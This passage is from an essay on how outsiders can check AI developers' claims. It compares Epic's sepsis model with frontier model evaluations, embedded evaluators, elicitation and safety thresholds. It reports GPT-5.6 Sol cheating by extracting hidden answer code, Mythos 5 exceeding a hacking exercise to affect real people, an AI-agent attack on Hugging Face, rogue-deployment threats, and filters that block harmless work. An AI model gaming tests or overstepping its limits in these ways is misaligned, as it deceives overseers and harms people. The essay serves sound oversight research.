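On the same benchmark, Epoch AI found that changing only the harness changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. It describes two reasonable ways to choose a harness. One is to run every model in the same simple harness, which suits comparing models. The other is to use the best product available for each model, which suits measuring the most that current AI can do but no longer gives a clean comparison. Developers will naturally choose the second, while many independent testers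 choose the first.

Some of the variation comes from technical details of how a model is run. The Chinese developer MiniMax reports that its model scored 23 percentage points higher through the company's own interface than through the standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a second AI model plays the user. Many independent testers run open models on other companies' computers, and Epoch AI found that some of these services cut responses short or returned errors. With one service, the reasoning-effort setting never reached gpt-oss-120b, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high. A tester who didn't notice the problem would have published a score that was too low and attributed it to the model.

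Developers also have trouble with infrastructure, which is why OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. If a model solved 70% of the 477 and would have failed the other 23, its score on the full set would be 67%. The true loss was probably smaller than three points, but many of the leads that developers announce are also smaller than that.

Differences in test conditions mislead most when scores are used to compare models. Lawrence Chan, in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), describes how OpenAI launched GPT-4o with a score of 88.7% on MMLU. OpenAI had prompted the model to reason step by step, but compared its score with those that rival models had got without such a prompt. Tested the same way as the rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from a year earlier, although the newer GPT-4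 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results.

Chan nevertheless concludes that specific claims about benchmark scores are "almost always correct". He thinks readers go wrong when they take the headline from a press release and ignore the model versions and methods in the small print. But readers can check those details only if the developer publishes them.

### What a report has to state

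For a reader to know what a score means, the report needs to give at least:

- the exact version of the model, and whether customers can use that version
- how many other versions and settings the developer tried, and how it chose the one it reported
- the edition of the benchmark, any questions left out, and whether the developer had access to the questions or answers
- the number of attempts at each question, and the rule for turning them into one result
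- the harness, including prompts, tools and internet access, and the effort setting or the limit on computing power
- how the testers graded responses, including ones in the wrong format and ones lost to technical errors
- the margin of error, and whether it reflects the choice of questions, the luck of each run or both
- for comparisons, whether the other models ran under the same conditions

A report on a warning system such as the ESM should also define the outcome and its time of onset, and state how far ahead of onset a warning counts, which scores from each patient entered the calculation, and how repeat alerts were handled. It should also say how long patients with and without the outcome were typically observed, because otherwise a reader can't tell whether a worthless model would score 0.5.

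None of this requires a developer to reveal trade secrets such as training data or model weights. Most of it is already in the files the testers used to run the test. Where a choice changes the score a lot, the developer can publish two scores, one for the settings customers get and one for the best it could achieve.

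## Who can check a developer's claim, and with what access?

Michigan Medicine needed little from Epic to test the Epic Sepsis Model because it already ran the model, stored its scores and had the charts showing which patients later developed sepsis. Outsiders can run frontier models too, but usually only the public versions. Much of the evidence for a safety claim is inside the company, in training records, unreleased models and logs of what its own AI agents do. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outside evaluators see some of that evidence, on terms that fell short of what many evaluators had asked for.

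### How a hospital can test a secret model

The Michigan team tested the model without examining how it worked, by comparing its scores with what later happened to each patient. They didn't need Epic's training data, and they could choose their own definition of sepsis. To find out whether the model was picking up doctors' suspicions, Kamran and colleagues later needed the time of every order for antibiotics or a blood culture, which the hospital also had.

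The patients' charts mattered at least as much as the model's scores. Anyone with the software and some patient data could have produced scores, but checking them required knowing what happened to the patients. Hospitals keep charts to treat people and send bills, so they would have them whether or not a software company wanted its model tested.

By testing the model as a black box, the Michigan researchers could show that it did worse on their patients, but they had to infer the reasons from what Epic had disclosed about its methods. Outsiders also couldn't repeat Epic's own test, because Epic hadn't named the health systems that supplied its development data.

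### Why so few hospitals did it

Any of Epic's 170 customers for the model could in principle have run a similar test, but Patel and colleagues found only three outside studies of version 1 that they could pool. Such a test requires people who can extract tens of thousands of records, choose a definition of sepsis and defend it in a journal. Many hospitals buy a ready-made model because they can't spare such people.

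Nobody had to test the model independently before Epic sold it. Epic also kept information about the model's performance confidential, which made it harder for a hospital with a different result to publicly compare it with Epic's.

Some hospitals also had a financial reason to use the model. The health news outlet STAT reported in a 2021 investigation that Epic had paid hospitals as much as $1 million for adopting its algorithms, including the one for sepsis. A hospital that is paid to adopt a model has less reason to spend money testing whether it works. The payments don't show that any hospital hid a bad result, and Michigan Medicine published one.

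### What each kind of access can test

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them query a model and see its outputs. White-box access lets an auditor inspect the model's internal calculations and retrain it, while "outside-the-box" access covers things such as the developer's code, data, documentation and internal test results. Retraining a model may uncover abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out, and reading the developer's documents helps an auditor know where to look for faults.

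For frontier models, access comes in roughly five forms:

| Access | What outsiders get | What they can test | What they still can't see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public interface | The released model with its safeguards | Benchmark scores, everyday reliability, ways around the safeguards | What the model can do without safeguards |
| Early access | A nearly finished model, often for days or weeks | The same things, before the public relies on the model | Abilities that take longer to find |
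| No safeguards | A model that doesn't block dangerous requests | Whether it could help with a weapon or a cyberattack | How training produced those abilities |
| Internals and training records | Weights, training data and earlier versions | Contamination, and whether training rewarded deception | How the company's staff and agents use the model |
| Internal use | Logs, monitoring systems and conversations with staff | Whether the company follows its own safety rules | Anything that nobody logged or mentioned |

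The access an evaluator needs depends on the claim. Epic had claimed that its model ranked patients well on average, and a large sample of ordinary cases can test an average. Many safety claims are about something that should almost never happen, which a sample can't rule out. Suppose testers run a model n times and never see it deceive anyone. If the true rate of deception is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

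p ≈ 3 / n

A system that has no failures in 1,000 test runs could still fail 0.3% of the time, or about 3,000 times in a million uses. The rate could be even higher if the tests don't resemble real use. Evaluators with access to training records and internal logs can find problems that a feasible number of test runs would miss.

Safeguards cause another problem for public testers. In independent tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the safeguards passed some tasks to another model, so the results partly reflected that model's ability. A low score might still be a fair guide to what customers get, but it doesn't measure Fable 5's own ability. Public testers couldn't test Anthropic's Mythos 5 at all because it was unreleased.

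An AI company's terms of service can forbid much of what a safety tester does, such as trying to get harmful responses, and the company can close the tester's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people who test models in good faith, and to protect their accounts from suspension. This would make public testing safer for testers, but it wouldn't give them access to anything the company keeps private.

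### Early access still relies on the developer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, tested Mythos 5 before Anthropic deployed it. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks through an API, a connection that lets programs send requests to a model (METR, 2026). Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated could solve. METR didn't have enough hard tasks ready to put an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this judgment on the tests, trends in earlier models, and a little information from Anthropic.

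For the next version, Mythos 5.1, the evidence came mainly from Anthropic. METR (2026) relied on the company's scores for 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. METR also had ten business days of access, during which it ran a few tests of its own. It worked without pay, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text for the system card.

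METR disclosed these conditions, and it could presumably have refused to approve a text it disagreed with. But the Michigan researchers designed, ran and reported their own test, while readers of this system card got an outsider's opinion of measurements that were mostly the developer's own. That opinion is useful because a specialist may spot a weak argument that most readers would miss, but it is much less useful if the measurements are wrong.

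METR found a weak argument in an Anthropic risk report from February 2026. Anthropic said in the report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the report using unpublished material and objected that the survey had too few respondents and too few response options to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one.

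METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. So Anthropic's claim was probably right even though its published case was weak, and nobody could have learned that by rerunning a benchmark.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered whole companies instead of single models. Participating companies shared models and other information, and METR examined whether the companies' internal AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission. An evaluator can properly test a claim about this risk only with sight of internal use, the last form of access in the table.

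### The pledges of September 2026

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late. A model can cause harm inside the company developing it long before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo says that testing finished models couldn't have caught the problem behind that summer's attack by OpenAI's AI agents on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

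In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September. Later that month the White House Accord on Super Intelligence added a voluntary commitment to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

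On 18 September more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter sets out five conditions:

- AI companies don't own or govern the evaluators, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with it or with one another.
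- Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms, can speak directly to the company's board, and publish their findings and evidence. The company may ask for redactions only for a limited time and to protect a few critical interests, such as security and intellectual property.
- Evaluators have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
- Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

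The conditions on publication and access have caused the most trouble.

### Who decides what the public can read

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to their rivals. The talks had covered having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring people embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

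Another person told Reuters that to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need the information the company most wants to protect. For example, a company's training methods may be its main advantage over competitors and also the main evidence about whether its model has learned to deceive.

Two days later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work, and that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic has given the six-person METR team company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk teams have. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues who work on risk.

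Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides what falls within them. The categories include customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of Anthropic's models (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

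METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows the effect of such terms. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers can't choose between those interpretations without seeing the evidence.

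Even so, the access led to a correction that outside testing couldn't have produced. In its public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under 2 in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall figure was above 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

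The public statement agreed with that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2. But "not yet by a factor of 2" could also describe a speed-up of 1.3, so a reader couldn't have known how close the company was to 2 or how unsure it was. Epic's accuracy range may also have been correct but misleading.

METR also reviewed the August report's broader argument about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Despite the redactions, METR's findings on the pace of research raised concern in the field, and some people called for new regulation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

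### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a separate subject:

| Assessor | Subject | Access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
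| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Model internals, which it studies with its own software |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, with transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests |

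In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and gets rewarded for success. METR can set its own priorities within the run OpenAI selected. It has also preliminarily agreed to do a second assessment that will cover the monitors meant to catch misbehaving models.

Transluce's assessment of OpenAI is the closest to the question the sepsis study raised, because it will examine the developer's tests and not only the model. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can see the model's raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from training and testing, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and must also approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

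Transluce itself writes that this access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the four evaluators are good choices but the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. He accepts that it may satisfy OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord.

Critics focus on how little contact the assessors have with OpenAI's staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for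 such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

A rule like this matters most for employees who know about a problem that their managers would rather not discuss. OpenAI dismissed researchers over contact with METR, which gives such employees another reason to keep quiet.

### What the assessors can publish, and who pays them

All the arrangements with public terms let the company ask for redactions, but their other restrictions differ. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and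 explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe its own limits an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but it can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because outsiders have no other way to test those models. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody above OpenAI's management will read the unpublished results. METR's agreement with Anthropic is less restrictive if Anthropic uses its redaction categories sparingly, but could be about as restrictive otherwise.

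Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a company that OpenAI recently wanted to own is an odd choice if the aim is to reassure the public.

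Anthropic doesn't pay METR, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and gets its money from individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and provide equipment and desks.

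An evaluator that works without pay avoids the most obvious conflict of interest but still depends somewhat on the companies it evaluates. AI companies have given METR access to models and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use, and METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that annoys a company may lose the access it needs for its next study. Hospitals, by contrast, had financial ties to Epic, since they paid for its software and some got money back for using it, but Epic couldn't take away their access to their patients' charts.

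### Are the secrets worth protecting?

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything. Some information could help people misuse its models, and some, such as details of its training and computing resources, is commercially sensitive. Both reasons are sound, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a weapon would be dangerous whoever wrote it, and a company that had to reveal its best training methods would be giving them to its competitors.

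Evaluators can also be attacked, and a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies would be an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, and the stolen key worked only for public models, but METR treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

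Evaluators reply that they can protect secrets and still inform the public. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest level only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, which they discuss under a codename. The embedded teams work on the company's own computers, so less of the sensitive material has to leave the company. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that technical, physical and legal precautions could make deep access reasonably safe.

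These precautions deal with accidental leaks and theft, but they don't settle the harder part of the dispute, which is what an evaluator should be allowed to publish. The AI Evaluator Forum's proposal to put a time limit on redactions would help with some of this. A training method that could help a competitor in November 2026 may be common knowledge a year later, and METR could then publish the evidence it had to leave out. Instructions for misusing a model might have to stay secret much longer.

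### An evaluator in the building

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. Gyges, writing before the METR team started, argued that the comparison is misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. He added that METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, citing its own disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. He argued that financial auditors with ties like these would have to withdraw.

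METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. It told the public that Anthropic's evidence in February was inadequate, that Anthropic had miscounted a survey response, and that the company's models might have crossed a warning threshold by July. An evaluator anxious to please Anthropic would probably have left those findings out. But METR would still have no power if Anthropic decided to end the arrangement, and a less principled evaluator could work under the same terms.

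Even an evaluator with full access needs a method for drawing conclusions from it, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Good scores on the existing tests may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on them. She wants the evidence to be public so that more people can help work out what the standards should be.

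Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said at a conference that reviewers need expertise suited to the system they review and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. She added that reviewers who test a model without its harness can misjudge what the whole agent can do, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

The Michigan researchers had a much easier job here. They disagreed with Epic about the definition of sepsis, but they could choose from several accepted definitions, use a standard measure of accuracy and count 2,552 cases. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model would undermine its developer's control has no comparable collection of cases. The Michigan researchers could therefore get a clear result from very limited access, while METR had far more access to Anthropic and still got evidence it could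 interpret in several ways.

Brundage and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that, at the start of the year, outsiders had no reliable way to judge whether the leading companies' safety and security claims were accurate. They propose four levels of assurance, from an audit of one system over a limited period to continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The embedded pilots let evaluators see far more than a public interface does, but they don't reach the top level, because the company still controls much of what the evaluators see.

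### Checks that need the developer's consent

Customers can still test some claims about frontier models much as Michigan Medicine tested Epic's. An insurer that uses a model to sort policyholders' claims can check the model's output against its own records of how each claim turned out and measure how often the model was right, without the developer's help. The result will be more relevant to its business than a benchmark score.

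The comparison with hospitals doesn't hold when a claim is about all users, or about models the public can't use. Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that data on how people use AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. In a pilot, it let three outside groups design studies of that data, but it ran the data collection itself and gave them only aggregate results to analyse. The hospital equivalent would be Epic keeping the patient charts and sending researchers a summary.

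Evaluators depend even more on the developer's consent for access to training records, internal logs and models without safeguards. The developer can refuse, narrow or withdraw that access, and an evaluator who objects can usually do little beyond telling the public. Anthropic set itself a target of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't yet settled what Transluce will be allowed to see.

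## What changes when the developer gains from a low score, or the model can recognise a test?

Epic clearly stood to gain from a high accuracy figure, so anyone who distrusted the figure knew to suspect that it was too high. The developer of a frontier model likewise gains from high scores in programming or mathematics. But it gains from a low score on a test of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, because a low score lets it release the model with fewer safeguards.

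The comparison with Epic also fails because recent AI models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they do. The Epic Sepsis Model was a fixed formula that gave the same patient record the same score whether or not anyone was studying it.

### What a high score costs

Many AI developers have published safety frameworks, which list dangerous abilities and the precautions the company will take if a model has them. Anthropic's framework has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the model above CB-1 and below CB-2, "with some uncertainty".

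Finding a dangerous ability creates problems for the company. Claude Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, has filters that stop it from helping with risky work in biology and hacking. Because the model is better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic set the filters cautiously, and it admits that they will block some harmless requests too. After OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, it paused any internal work with such models that didn't meet its new security rules, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

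When a developer gains from a low score, the error to fear is understating what a model can do, the opposite of Epic's error. Customers who buy a model because of an exaggerated programming score will discover the exaggeration when they use it, but if a developer underestimates how much a model could help a terrorist, the public may not find out until somebody has tried to use it that way.

The most likely cause of such an underestimate is weak elicitation, which means that testers do too little to bring out the model's best performance. They may give it too few attempts or poor tools, or test a version that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Suppose a model could do 80% of the tasks in a test but refuses three-quarters of those. It would score 20%, but anyone who got around the refusals would have a model that scores 80%. Developers can avoid this problem by testing a "helpful-only"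 version, which lacks the safeguards.

Elicitation can be weak even when nobody cheats. Engineers who get a surprisingly low score on a programming benchmark will suspect a fault in their set-up and look for it. A low score on a test of whether the model can help build weapons is good news for the company, so they have less reason to look for a fault.

### One attempt or fifty

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a certain task each time it tries. A developer that reports single attempts will publish a success rate of about 5%, which looks low. But someone who wants the task done can keep trying. The chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of at least one success is

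1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A persistent user would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once after only 14 attempts. The published figure could also easily be zero, because a developer that tries the task ten times has a 60% chance of never seeing a success.

As with any pass@k score, repeated attempts help less if they tend to fail for the same reason. The gain also depends on how easily someone can detect a failure and try again. A hacker can often tell at once whether an attack has worked, and can run the model again if it hasn't, although failed attacks may alert the target. Someone trying to grow a pathogen might need weeks of laboratory work to learn that the model's instructions were wrong, so 50 attempts would be unrealistic. A single-attempt figure is therefore likely to understate the danger more for hacking than for biology.

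Anthropic once counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of ten tries, because a model that passes 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, quotes this old policy in his June 2025 review for AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He writes that by then Anthropic and OpenAI were both giving models one attempt at each AI research task. Google DeepMind had also done so, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only AI research test. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72.

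Stein-Perlman found weak elicitation in other forms too. Meta had tested a model's hacking ability and concluded that it wasn't dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic got 0.21 from its Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had got 0.51 from the same model.

He acknowledges that he cherry-picked these examples because companies publish too little for a systematic study, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. Anthropic said its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Meta's conclusion was right, since its model wasn't dangerous even at a score of 100%, but Meta's tests gave it no good reason to reach that conclusion. Still, the errors are far bigger than most gaps between public benchmark scores.

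### A score without a threshold

Stein-Perlman's main complaint is that developers publish scores and the conclusion that the model is safe enough, but usually don't explain how they got from one to the other. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model. The model did so well on one that the test could barely measure further progress, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't say what result would have led it to conclude that they already could. Google DeepMind gave scores from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without saying how well people do on them.

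Anthropic had said that one biology test had become too easy to rule out danger from Claude Sonnet 3.7. In its report on the Claude 4 models, it said they scored below the threshold on that test but didn't mention its earlier doubts.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*, a review from later in 2025, makes the point more gently, recommending greater transparency in the areas where companies still report little.

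The complaint still applied in November 2026. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had teams work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help, and graders rated their reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that the model was probably below CB-2, but asks what higher number would have met the threshold. He doubts that this method would reveal a dangerous jump in ability in advance.

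If a company doesn't fix that number in advance, it can describe almost any score as "not yet". The frameworks don't help much. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 of them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because the frameworks used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Several companies judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let all of them lower their standards together.

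These grades are harsh on a young field, as Stelling and colleagues accept. They also measure the companies' written promises, which may be better or worse than their actual practice. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so the field's newness alone can't explain the low median.

A company can also change the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a badly worded threshold, and Anthropic at least announced the changes. Stelling and colleagues found that other revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification, so outsiders can't tell whether a company learned something or just wanted a looser commitment.

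### What outside bodies found in 2026

Outside evaluators have mostly agreed with the developers' conclusions about dangerous abilities, though often on weaker evidence than their agreement suggests. METR (2026) judged that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research. It relied partly on information from Anthropic, much as it had for Mythos 5.1.

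METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on one decision about scoring. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

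| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A company could quote 270 hours to impress investors or 11 hours to reassure a regulator, both from the same runs. METR trusted none of the figures. It still agreed with OpenAI that the model was below the highest threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the text, but METR says it didn't change any conclusions at their request.

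METR went further than Anthropic on automated research and thought the company's models might have crossed an early warning threshold by July. But its estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's team spent 11 weeks on the question, interviewed about 15 employees and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, so the same work could support a lower figure than Anthropic's own. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have declared the threshold crossed when it released Mythos 5.2.

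The clearest case of an outsider finding more than the developer comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses for public models and left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI published its findings on 4 August. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

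### Reasons to report a danger

Developers also have reasons not to hide dangerous abilities. Under SB-53, California can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own safety framework. But that is a small sum for a leading AI company, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law could even encourage companies to write vague frameworks, which are harder to violate.

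Reputation probably matters more. Stelling and colleagues cite research in which companies often responded to public ratings, especially when hiring or relations with regulators were at stake. A developer would also look incompetent or dishonest if an attacker used a model it had called harmless. Brundage and colleagues want insurers and government buyers to add to this pressure by asking for audits, though this was a proposal rather than a description of the market in January 2026.

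A company may also gain from making its models look powerful. *Against credulous AI hype* (2026), a forum post, argues that Anthropic publicised the abilities of an unreleased model to build excitement before selling shares to the public. The post offers no direct evidence of that motive, but the incentive is real, because a model that frightens security experts will also interest investors. Companies also sell some dangerous abilities as products. Anthropic's September system card describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the company's strongest models yet at cybersecurity tasks, and Mythos 5.1 powers Claude Security, a service that finds weaknesses in customers' code. It is therefore hard to say whether the company gains more from a high hacking score or a low one. Nobody sells help with biological weapons, so companies have a clearer interest in a low score there, although they do sell models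 to biologists.

Developers have sometimes declared a danger before they were sure of it. In 2025 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological abilities and gave it stronger safeguards, but judged that the weaker Sonnet 4 did not need them. OpenAI tightened security around GPT-6 Astra as soon as it determined that the model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its framework. A model at that level can, with the right tools, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached it.

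These decisions are good evidence that developers don't simply choose the convenient result. But OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger protections, and Anthropic still released Opus 4. A threshold that forced a company to withhold a finished model would test the company's honesty more.

Anthropic was less cautious about a test of whether Mythos 5.1 could run campaigns to manipulate people. The helpful-only version scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are sensible, but simulated people are a doubtful guide to real ones whether the score is high or low, and Anthropic might not have raised that objection to a low score.

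### Models that recognise a test

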